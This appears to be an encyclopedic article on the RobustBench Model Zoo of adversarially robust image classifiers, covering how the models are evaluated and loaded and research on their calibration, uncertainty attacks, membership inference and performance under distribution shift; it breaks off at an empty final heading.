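# The RobustBench Model Zoo and the research done with its models

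## What the Model Zoo contains and how researchers load it

The RobustBench Model Zoo is a collection of trained image classifiers that anyone can download and run through the Python package `robustbench`. Most had training meant to help them handle altered images, whether an attacker computed the change to each pixel or the change came from ordinary causes such as noise, blur and fog. The Zoo is part of a benchmark that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *RobustBench* (2020), along with a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers under one fixed test. The leaderboard lists more classifiers than the Zoo, which holds saved weights (checkpoints) only for those whose authors agreed to share them.

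Researchers can load many robust models through the package's single interface, so they also use it to study how these models differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. How much they can conclude from these comparisons depends on what the collection contains and how its numbers are produced.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A classifier *f* takes an image *x*, which is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. If *y* is the correct class, Croce and colleagues define a successful adversarial perturbation as a vector δ for which

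$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta.$$

The altered image *x* + δ is the adversarial example. The set Δ contains every change the attacker may make, and it defines the threat model. The benchmark uses sets of the form ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ threat model, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel value. Under ℓ2, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, ε is 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. For ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, ε is 4/255 under ℓ∞. Changes this small should not alter the correct label.

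The two threat models allow quite different changes, so a model that withstands one kind may fail against the other. The ℓ∞ limit allows an attacker to move each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255. Moving all of them by that much produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can move a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

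Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in Δ. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead attack the model by searching Δ for a change that causes an error. If the search fails, the image counts as robust, although a better search might have succeeded. The result is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value, and the benchmark leaves them out.

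The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the model's loss changes with each pixel value, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside Δ if it has left, and repeats. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that need no tuning:

1. PGD with automatic step sizes, raising the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
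2. The same search with the "difference of logits ratio", a loss that does not change when a model multiplies all its scores by a constant.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that pushes an image into a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and sees only the model's outputs, with no access to gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. For common corruptions, the benchmark averages accuracy over corruption types and severities, without running an attack.

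Some defenses make a gradient search fail without making the model more robust. Croce and colleagues therefore admit only models that meet three conditions. The gradients with respect to the input must generally be nonzero, since otherwise the search has no direction to follow. The forward pass must be deterministic, because randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and can give the same image different labels on different runs. The forward pass must also contain no optimization loop, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or requires a lot of computation. These conditions exclude whole families of defenses from the collection, a bias that Croce and colleagues acknowledge.

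Even within these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. A model by Xiao and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack with thirty restarts, instead of the one AutoAttack uses, lowered it to 7.40%. Square Attack uses the least information about the model, so its much greater success than the gradient attacks run before it was a warning sign. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the leaderboard accepts lower figures from outside attacks.

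### Loading a model

Before the package existed, a researcher who wanted to compare ten robust models had to make ten sets of published code work together. The models differed slightly in architecture and in the input scaling they required. Scaling mistakes are easy to make and can make a model look far more robust than it is. For example, many CIFAR-10 models subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.25. An attacker who applied the 8/255 budget after that step would in effect be using about 2/255. Each model in the Model Zoo does its own scaling, so every model accepts ordinary pixel values and every attack uses the same units. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of robustbench*, version 0.2.1 fixed a CIFAR-100 model in the Model Zoo that had scored poorly because its rescaling step was missing.

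The package's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench*, shows how to load a model in one line:

```
model = load_model(model_name='Carmon2019Unlabeled', dataset='cifar10', threat_model='Linf')
```

The name combines the first author, the year and the first word of the paper's title. The function looks it up in a dictionary for the given dataset and threat model, builds the right PyTorch network, downloads the weights from Google Drive and returns a model ready to run. Readers need the dataset and threat model as well as the name to identify which model a study used. For instance, `Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16` is the name of one CIFAR-10 checkpoint under ℓ∞, with 93.25% clean accuracy, and of another under ℓ2, with 95.54%.

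Companion functions load the test images. `load_cifar10` returns as many images and labels as the user asks for, and `load_cifar10c` does the same for corrupted images of a chosen type and severity. The package downloads the CIFAR datasets automatically, but users must download the ImageNet images themselves because of the ImageNet licence.

A third function, `benchmark()`, takes a model, a dataset, a threat model and a budget, and returns clean and robust accuracy. It can also write both to a JSON file. The submitter then adds the paper, venue, architecture, use of additional data and the paper's reported robust accuracy by hand. The file for `Rice2020Overfitting` lists 85.34% clean accuracy, 58% reported robust accuracy and 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Researchers can use these files to study overstated robustness across papers without running any models.

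RobustBench adds models to the Model Zoo with their authors' permission, under the MIT licence unless the authors choose another. Authors who want to keep a checkpoint private can send it to the maintainers for testing and have the model listed on the leaderboard without adding it to the Zoo.

### What fifty images can tell

The package page then shows attacks on the Carmon model, a WideResNet-28-10 (a residual network 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width), using 50 test images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. A simple PGD attack from FoolBox, a separate library, reduces that to 29, or 58%. The first AutoAttack component leaves 27 correct, or 54%, and the second leaves 26, or 52%. The full evaluation of the same model gives a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

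The strongest test gives the highest accuracy because it uses a different set of images. The first three figures come from the same 50 images, on which better attacks lowered accuracy from 58% to 52%, a difference of only three images. The last figure comes from the full test set of 10,000. Running the remaining attacks on the original 50 images could not have raised the 52%, so the 7.5-point difference must come from the choice of images. A difference of that size is unsurprising because, with a true robust accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 7 points for 50 images and half a point for 10,000.

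The leaderboard's ImageNet evaluation uses a fixed subset of 5,000 images, so the gap between its two highest ℓ∞ entries, 59.68% and 59.56%, amounts to six images.

### Size and upkeep

The NeurIPS 2021 version of the RobustBench paper reported 89 Model Zoo entries. The package page listed 206 rows in May 2026.

| Dataset and threat model | 2021 paper | Package page, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 39 | 76 |
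| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 17 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 7 | 17 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 14 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 2 | 12 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 30 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 89 | 206 |

Going by model names, thirteen rows repeat a model from another table, which leaves 193 distinct models. Three of these are standard models: a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet for ImageNet.

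Growth has since slowed. The last full release on GitHub, version 1.1, dates from September 2022. At the end of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the code as 31 March 2025. An account whose name matches none of the paper's authors uploaded version 1.1.1 to PyPI on 11 April 2025, and it was still the current version there in May 2026. The package page recommends installing directly from GitHub, so two researchers who both report using RobustBench may have run different code. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares RobustBench models with standard ones, noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024.

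Researchers still use the collection. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) loads its standard WideResNets through the package. Croce and colleagues originally intended the collection for testing new attacks, among other purposes.

### A sample that nobody designed

The Model Zoo contains models that their authors chose to submit. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table, 61 of the 76 rows use a WideResNet, alone or as part of a larger system. Three WideResNets from one paper, `Rebuffi2021Fixing`, share a training recipe, but their robust accuracy rises with size, from 60.73% at depth 28 and width 10 to 64.20% at depth 70 and width 16, then to 64.58% at depth 106.

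Training data has a larger effect. `Gowal2020Uncovering_70_16` reaches 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy, while the same network trained with extra images reaches 91.10% and 65.87%. By Bunzel's count, 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models used additional data, compared with one of the thirty ImageNet models. The leaderboard's extra-data label does not cover all added images, since the box is unticked for a model whose training included a million synthetic ones.

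Some entries are also closely related to each other. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with a standard one. A copy of the leaderboard on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website lists `Kang2021Stable` as a modification of one of the Rebuffi models. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator before each activation function of an already trained robust model to suppress small variations around a channel's mean. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) required ImageNet models independent of those used for its test images, and excluded seven of the 24 highest-ranked models, three of them because they built on another entry's checkpoint.

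The MeanSparse entries also show how much a model's rank can depend on the attack used to test it. The MeanSparse paper cites RobustBench rankings as evidence that the operator raises the best robust accuracy. In Bunzel's figures, which use AutoAttack alone, a MeanSparse model leads all four ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tables. The package page gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and the same four models score 2.2 to 3.2 points lower there. The operator brings no improvement on those figures, since each of the six MeanSparse entries on the page scores slightly below the ordinary entry with the matching architecture. For the largest CIFAR-10 model, the accuracy is 73.10% with MeanSparse and 73.71% without it.

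These facts limit what researchers can conclude from a trend across the collection. If a property correlates strongly with robust accuracy across the 75 robust CIFAR-10 models, the cause may not be robustness itself. The more robust models also tend to be larger, newer, trained on more data and more accurate on unaltered images, and any of these differences could produce the correlation. Near-copies also count as separate data points while adding little evidence. Comparisons between robust and standard models are even less reliable, because the CIFAR-10 tables include only one standard checkpoint and the CIFAR-100 tables include none. Isolating the effect of robustness requires pairs of models that differ only in adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated along the way). A separate package listed on PyPI, `robustvsnormalzoo`, supplies such pairs.

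### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

VanillaBench addresses the missing standard models. Bunzel subtracted a standard model's clean accuracy from that of each of 186 leaderboard models, including some that the Model Zoo does not offer. The result depends heavily on the choice of standard model. One comparison uses the best published classifier for the dataset, whatever its design. Another uses a standard model of the same architecture, which comes closer to measuring the clean accuracy lost through robust training itself.

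| Models | Number | Mean gap to best standard model | Mean gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The gaps are in percentage points. Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact architecture. For example, the popular WideResNet-70-16 is compared with a much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The exact matches still show a loss in accuracy of 4.0 to 14.0 points, though the CIFAR-100 figure is based on ten models.

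Bunzel took the standard models' accuracies from older papers and code collections and did not train any of these models. The standard and robust models in a pair can therefore differ in training recipe and data as well as in adversarial training. Where only the robust model was trained on extra images, adversarial training probably lowers accuracy by more than the table shows.

Two models beat their matched baselines, but neither is much of an exception. The 0.40-point lead in the ℓ2 group is consistent with comparing a WideResNet-70-16, trained on extra data, with the smaller stand-in. The ImageNet model, which leads by 0.39 points, appears to be the standard ResNet-50, counted among the robust models by mistake. The 29 robust ImageNet models on the package page average 73.01% clean accuracy, and adding the ResNet-50 raises the average to 73.12%, exactly what Bunzel reports for 30 models.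 Without the ResNet-50, the mean ImageNet gap grows from 8.5 to about 8.8 points.

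## Calibration and other uses of model confidence

Clean and robust accuracy depend only on which class a model scores highest. The class scores also give a confidence for each prediction, which can be used, for example, to choose which images a human should check. Adversarial training changes this confidence a great deal. Most robust checkpoints in the Model Zoo are right far more often than their confidence implies, while standard models tend to be overconfident.

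### From scores to confidence

A classifier converts its scores *z*, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\hat p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

The temperature *T* is 1 by default. The model's confidence is the largest of the probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred images that it classifies with 80% confidence, it should classify about eighty correctly. If it gets only sixty right, it is overconfident, and if it gets ninety-five right, it is underconfident.

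Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch. It sorts the *N* test images into *M* groups $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Croce and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width. Because of the absolute value, an ECE of 20% can mean either overconfidence or underconfidence.

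Temperature rescaling corrects a trained model's confidence by dividing its logits by a constant, called the temperature. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, and one above 1 lowers it. Suppose a ten-class model gives one class a logit of 2 and the other nine a logit of 0. Its confidence is $e^2/(e^2+9)$, or 45%. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 4 and 0, and the confidence rises to 86%. If the model is right on 86% of such images, rescaling has removed a calibration error of 41 points. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order, so the predicted class stays the same for both clean and adversarial examples, and rescaling affects neither clean nor robust accuracy.

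### Underconfidence in the Model Zoo

Croce and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Zoo's ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10. The robust models averaged 21%, compared with 4% for the standard model. For most of them, the best temperature for rescaling confidence was below 1, which means they were underconfident. The only overconfident models were the standard one and `Ding2020MMA`, whose training maximizes the distance between each image and the decision boundary instead of using a fixed attack budget.

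The worst-calibrated model was `Pang2020Boosting`, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 70%. It classifies 85% of clean images correctly, so if it is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is only about 15%, close to the 10% of a ten-class model that assigns equal probability to every class.

To find the best temperature, Croce and colleagues tried every value from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001, along with the reciprocal of each, up to 1,000. They checked that no model's best temperature lay at the edge of this grid. Because they had only one number to choose, they could minimize ECE directly, whereas earlier work had minimized cross-entropy because its optimizer needed a differentiable loss. They mention no separate set of images for this search, so the rescaled errors may be slightly too low, though fitting a single number can cause only a little overfitting.

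Temperature rescaling removed most, but not all, of the difference in calibration between robust and standard models. A single temperature cannot fix a model that is underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others. Croce and colleagues concluded that robust training itself should include calibration. *GF-Score* (2026) also uses a fitted temperature on 22 RobustBench models, but for a certified robustness score rather than to correct the models' confidence.

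The RobustBench paper's appendix shows that most ℓ2 models are underconfident and have a higher ECE than the standard model, both before and after rescaling. The main text says that ℓ2 models can be better calibrated than the standard model before rescaling, as `Engstrom2019Robustness` is, with an ECE of 1.41% against 3.71%. After rescaling, a model by Gowal and colleagues has an ECE only slightly lower than the standard model's, at 1.00% against 1.11%.

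### Less overconfident, yet worse calibrated

The RobustBench analysis had only one standard model for comparison. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues paired each robust model with a standard one of the same architecture. They took 71 robust checkpoints from the ℓ∞ leaderboards: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. They trained the standard CIFAR models themselves, without extra data, and used published ones for ImageNet.

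Their title seems to contradict the finding that robust models are worse calibrated, but they define overconfidence differently. It is the model's average confidence on its wrong predictions, *o*. Underconfidence, *u*, is the average amount by which confidence falls short of 100% on correct predictions. The two are related to ECE by

$$\bigl|\,o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{correct})\,\bigr| \le \text{ECE}.$$

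The expression inside the bars equals average confidence minus accuracy. A model can therefore have a low *o* and a high ECE if it is also too unsure of its correct answers. These invented figures show how:

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Confidence when correct | 99% | 70% |
| Confidence when wrong | 80% | 45% |
| Average confidence | 98% | 66% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +3 points | −19 points |

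The robust model is much less confident in its mistakes than the standard model, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 19%, while the standard model's can be as low as 3%.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Grabinski and colleagues found that robust models were consistently less overconfident in this sense, even on clean images. They also write that robust models are not always better calibrated. However, one of their tables suggests that they are better calibrated on CIFAR-10, with an average clean ECE of 0.19 for robust models and 0.67 for standard ones. The robust figure is close to RobustBench's 21%, but the standard figure cannot be an ordinary ECE for overconfident models. A model with 95% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average, and even the least accurate standard model in the study, at 76%, by at most 24. The paper defines ECE with an adjustable exponent,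 and a high exponent could produce such a number because it lets the worst group dominate. Whatever the cause, the table is poor evidence that robust training improves calibration on CIFAR-10.

The standard models are also a flawed baseline, because in ten of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs the standard model is less accurate on clean images than its robust partner. For the WideResNet-70-16, the standard version reaches 87.91% and one of the robust versions 92.23%. Some of the gap comes from the extra data used to train the robust models, but standard networks of this kind usually do better, so the training recipe probably did not suit the larger standard models.

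The pairs help explain the 70% ECE of `Pang2020Boosting`. This model normalizes its internal features and the weights of its last layer, which limits how far apart the logits can be. The standard model with the same design was also far less confident than the other standard models, so the high ECE is probably due more to the architecture than to adversarial training. Leaving this model out would lower the 21% average only to about 20%, if that average covers all 39 ℓ∞ checkpoints then in the Zoo.

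On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues found a lower ECE for the five robust models than for the standard ones. In an appendix, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for similar ResNets, with an average ECE of 0.09 for robust models and 0.27 for standard ones. However, in a test of longer training, the same appendix gives an average of only 0.04 for five standard ResNets. These five include two of the three standard architectures behind the 0.27 average, so either the checkpoints differ or the third architecture, a wide ResNet, accounts for most of the 0.27. The apparent benefit of robust training depends heavily on which standard checkpoint is used for comparison.

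The benefit disappeared with a wider selection of architectures. Across eleven pairs of ImageNet models, Hesse and colleagues found a slightly higher calibration error after adversarial training (0.0068 versus 0.0056, on a scale that combines ECE with a second measure), but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. They also found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration across all 326 models in their study, most of which had no adversarial training.

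### Why adversarial training can lower confidence

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation for the underconfidence in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They consider an image that belongs to class A with probability *z* and otherwise to class B, since some images are ambiguous. With unlimited data, the standard training loss is lowest when the model outputs *z* as its probability for class A, so the best model is perfectly calibrated.

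In adversarial training, an attacker pushes the output away from the correct class by some amount β. If the model's unattacked output for class A is α, the average loss is

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\left(z-\tfrac12\right).$$

The second form shows that the output moves toward 50%. With *z* = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model that minimizes the adversarial loss outputs 0.74, though it would be right 90% of the time. It lowers its confidence on every ambiguous image because a confident answer incurs a higher loss when the attacker succeeds.

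The proof covers only two classes, and it assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the attacker can move the output equally far in both directions. Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide for research rather than a complete theory.

Their measurements on 23 RobustBench models mostly agree with it. They report a signed ECE, in which positive values mean underconfidence. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models were underconfident. The two exceptions were overconfident by only 0.01. The CIFAR-10 values average 0.19, close to the RobustBench result, although the sample includes several models from 2022 and 2023. The ImageNet values average about 0.12.

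Adversarial training does not always have this effect. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained their own ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained model had an ECE of 7.7%, against 4.7% for the standard one, and both were overconfident. The proof assumes unlimited data, but a real network can overfit its training images and become overconfident on new ones, which may have happened here. The robust model is worse calibrated in both this experiment and the RobustBench analysis, but the direction of the error depends on the training recipe.

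Chiron and colleagues also tested networks with a fixed limit, known as a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the logits can change as the image changes. The network was underconfident by 23 points with a limit of 1 and overconfident by 5.5 points with a limit of 128. A network whose logits change slowly cannot easily switch from high confidence in one class to high confidence in another between two similar images. This may also help explain the underconfidence of the Zoo's models, since Croce and colleagues found that every robust WideResNet-28-10 had smoother outputs than the standard one. Low confidence alone does not make a model robust, though, because raising the temperature lowers confidence and makes the logits change more slowly without moving the decision boundary.

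### Attacks on the confidence itself

An attacker may want to change a model's confidence without changing its prediction. Lower confidence could send human reviewers many images that need no review, while higher confidence could let doubtful cases skip review. Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can lower or raise confidence, using the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and for ten classes it peaks at 2.30 when all are equally likely.

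For each of 8,000 test images per dataset, they ran 150 steps of PGD to find the highest entropy within the usual ℓ∞ budget, and another 150 to find the lowest. The difference is the uncertainty span, and a smaller span leaves the attacker less room. Four of the CIFAR-10 models show how the results vary:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Signed ECE, clean | After attack to raise confidence | After attack to lower confidence | Mean uncertainty span |
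|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Addepalli2022Efficient_RN18` | 52.48% | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.335 |
| `Peng2023Robust` | 71.07% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.368 |
| `Engstrom2019Robustness` | 49.25% | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 | 0.821 |
| `Xu2023Exploring_WRN-28-10` | 63.89% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.920 |

Underconfidence gives some protection against attacks that raise confidence. Even after such an attack, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models were overconfident. More robust models tended to have smaller spans, though Ledda and colleagues call the correlation slight. A small span is not always a good sign, since the Addepalli model has one of the smallest but is the worst calibrated of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. Its confidence is low on nearly every input, attacked or not. `Kang2021Stable` had the smallest span, 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues mark that figure as unreliable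 because the model's design interferes with gradient attacks.

The experiment included no standard models, so it shows only how robust models differ from one another. The claim that adversarial training protects confidence is based on the two-class proof and earlier experiments with undefended models.

### Recognizing unfamiliar images

A CIFAR-10 classifier assigns one of its ten classes to every image, even a photograph of a brick wall. Out-of-distribution detection uses the model's output to flag images that belong to none of the classes, most simply by rejecting any prediction with low confidence. Classifying unusual pictures of the same ten classes is a different task.

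The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance performance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a badly underconfident model can still have a high AUROC.

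Croce and colleagues tested how well the CIFAR-10 models detect out-of-distribution images, using CIFAR-100, SVHN house numbers, and the Describable Textures Dataset. The ℓ∞ models generally did worse than standard models. Extra training data can improve detection in standard models, but it brought no similar gain in robust ones. The ℓ2 models did about as well as standard models, and one by Augustin and colleagues did better because its training also optimizes detection under attack.

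Ledda and colleagues ran a related test on six robust WideResNets, using entropy in place of confidence. For images from ten CIFAR-100 classes, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84. For MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR photographs, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, and five of the six models did worse on these than on the CIFAR-100 images. They suggest that entropy reflects ambiguity between known classes and does not indicate that an image is unlike anything in the training data.

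They then altered the unfamiliar images to make the models more certain about them. With a budget of 8/255, AUROC on the CIFAR-100 images fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five models. For `Xu2023Exploring_WRN-28-10`, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the model was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than about CIFAR-10 test images. This weakness was not apparent from the model's robust accuracy of nearly 64%.

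### Identifying training images

Confidence can also leak information about the training data, because models are often more confident on images they were trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular image was in the training set, which could be a privacy problem if the images are, for example, medical scans. Croce and colleagues recorded each model's confidence in the correct class for training and test images, then found the threshold that best separated the two sets. The inference accuracy is the share of images that this threshold correctly identifies as training or test images.

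Even without the confidence, an attacker can guess that an image was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of training and test images, this guess is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}).$$

The difference in parentheses is the generalization gap. If a model classifies 100% of training images and 90% of test images correctly, the guess succeeds 55% of the time. Using adversarial examples can raise this success rate, because robust accuracy often drops more from training to test images. With robust accuracies of 80% and 50%, the guess would succeed 65% of the time.

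Croce and colleagues found no general tendency for robust training to worsen this leakage across the Zoo's models, although earlier work had reported one. Inference accuracy varied widely, was lower for some robust models than for the standard one, and did not correlate strongly with robust accuracy. Adversarial examples revealed more than clean images, but on them the attacker learned little more from the confidence than from the predicted label alone. Leakage mostly increased with the generalization gap. Methods that narrow the gap, such as stopping training early, should therefore also reduce leakage, and many robust training recipes already use them to improve robust accuracy.

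## Robust accuracy on shifted data and across classes

The leaderboard lists a single robust accuracy for each model, averaged over all classes of a test set whose images resemble the training images. A user may have foggy or noisy images instead, or care mainly about one class. Researchers have used the Zoo's models to test how well the average predicts performance in such cases.

### Two kinds of accuracy under shift

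A distribution shift changes what the images look like but keeps the same classes. Researchers can measure clean accuracy on the shifted images as they are, or robust accuracy after an attacker alters each one within the usual budget.

A model can classify corrupted images accurately and still have almost no robustness to adversarial attacks. `Diffenderfer2021Winning_LRR_CARD_Deck` leads the Zoo's CIFAR-10 corruption table, classifying 92.78% of corrupted images correctly. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked this model and measured a robust accuracy of 1.0% on the original test images and 0.5% on shifted ones.

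Croce and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for the Zoo's CIFAR-10 models on three datasets:

- CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity.
- CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new images from the same source as CIFAR-10.
- CINIC-10 adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes.

Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets. Robust accuracy on these datasets was measured with AutoAttack under the original threat model.

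The trend in clean accuracy may have little to do with robustness, because the Zoo's more robust models also tend to be more accurate on the original images. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and clean accuracy on shifted images in a much larger collection, which included many CIFAR-10 models with high clean accuracy and poor robustness.

Comparing models with the standard model gives better evidence that adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10-C. Four models in the corruption table also appear in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 tables, and all four beat the standard model's 73.46% accuracy on corrupted images. The weakest of them classifies 76.78% of the corrupted images correctly, although its clean accuracy of 85.32% is nine points below the standard model's. Croce and colleagues found the largest improvements among ℓ2 models. The ℓ2 version of a WideResNet-70-16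 by Rebuffi and colleagues scores 88.23%, while the ℓ∞ version scores 82.82%.

### Fog and ImageNet photographs

An average over 15 corruptions can hide a large loss on one of them. Croce and colleagues give an example on the package page, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with fog at the highest severity:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy in severe fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Standard` | 94.78% | 0.00% | 74.4% |
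| `Engstrom2019Robustness` | 87.03% | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| `Carmon2019Unlabeled` | 89.69% | 59.53% | 31.1% |
| `Rice2020Overfitting` | 85.34% | 53.42% | 22.0% |

The standard error for 1,000 images is at most 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain these gaps. The least robust of the three ℓ∞ models does best in fog, so leaderboard rank would have been a poor guide here.

The likely explanation is that adversarially trained models rely more on an image's coarse structure than standard models do. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found this difference in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* by filtering out fine detail and measuring how much of it each model needed to classify an image correctly. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, whereas fog obscures the coarse structure.

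On ImageNet, robust training can lower even the average accuracy on corrupted images. The Zoo's corruption table lists one ℓ∞ model for ImageNet, a WideResNet-50-2 with 36.09% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.48% for the standard ResNet-50. The robust model also has lower clean accuracy, 68.64% against 76.72%, but it loses no larger a share of it to the corruptions, as both models keep slightly more than half.

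That comparison involves two different architectures. Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models in a benchmark called ARES-Bench, where five robust checkpoints from RobustBench can be paired with standard models of the same architecture. Each cell below gives the standard model's score first and the robust model's second:

| Architecture | Original validation images | ImageNet-C | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
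|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 / 64.2 | 23.3 / 14.9 | 17.9 / 8.5 | 35.4 / 38.3 | 7.4 / 11.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 81.5 / 68.8 | 40.4 / 19.5 | 22.9 / 10.6 | 44.2 / 41.8 | 12.0 / 13.6 |
| XCiT-S | 82.4 / 73.3 | 50.1 / 28.5 | 23.7 / 12.7 | 45.0 / 45.7 | 19.5 / 18.4 |
| XCiT-M | 82.6 / 74.1 | 50.5 / 30.2 | 23.4 / 13.6 | 44.7 / 47.1 | 20.3 / 19.7 |
| XCiT-L | 83.0 / 75.1 | 50.2 / 32.0 | 23.7 / 13.4 | 46.2 / 49.0 | 20.4 / 19.9 |

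All scores are accuracies in percent except those for ImageNet-C. For ImageNet-C, Liu and colleagues divide a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early network, then average the ratios and subtract the result from one. A score of 0 means the model does as badly as AlexNet on average.

The robust models do much worse than the standard models on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. On ObjectNet, their accuracy is about 11 points lower on average. The gap is about the same on the original validation images, but on ObjectNet it amounts to half of the standard models' accuracy, which is only 22%.

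ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and four of the five robust models do better on it. Results are mixed on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures of photographs with those of paintings. Liu and colleagues also trained their own robust models, nearly all of which beat their standard counterparts on both datasets. They conclude that adversarial training makes models rely more on shape, which helps when the style changes but not when the viewpoint does.

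Vision transformers of the ViT family were an exception. Adversarial training raised ViT-S's average over the study's ten test sets from 34.0 to 35.2 and ViT-B's from 35.8 to 39.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples acted as extra training data for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. The standard ViTs were also weak baselines, with ViT-B reaching 75.8% on the validation images, compared with 83.6% for a version with self-supervised pre-training.

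### How much robustness survives a shift

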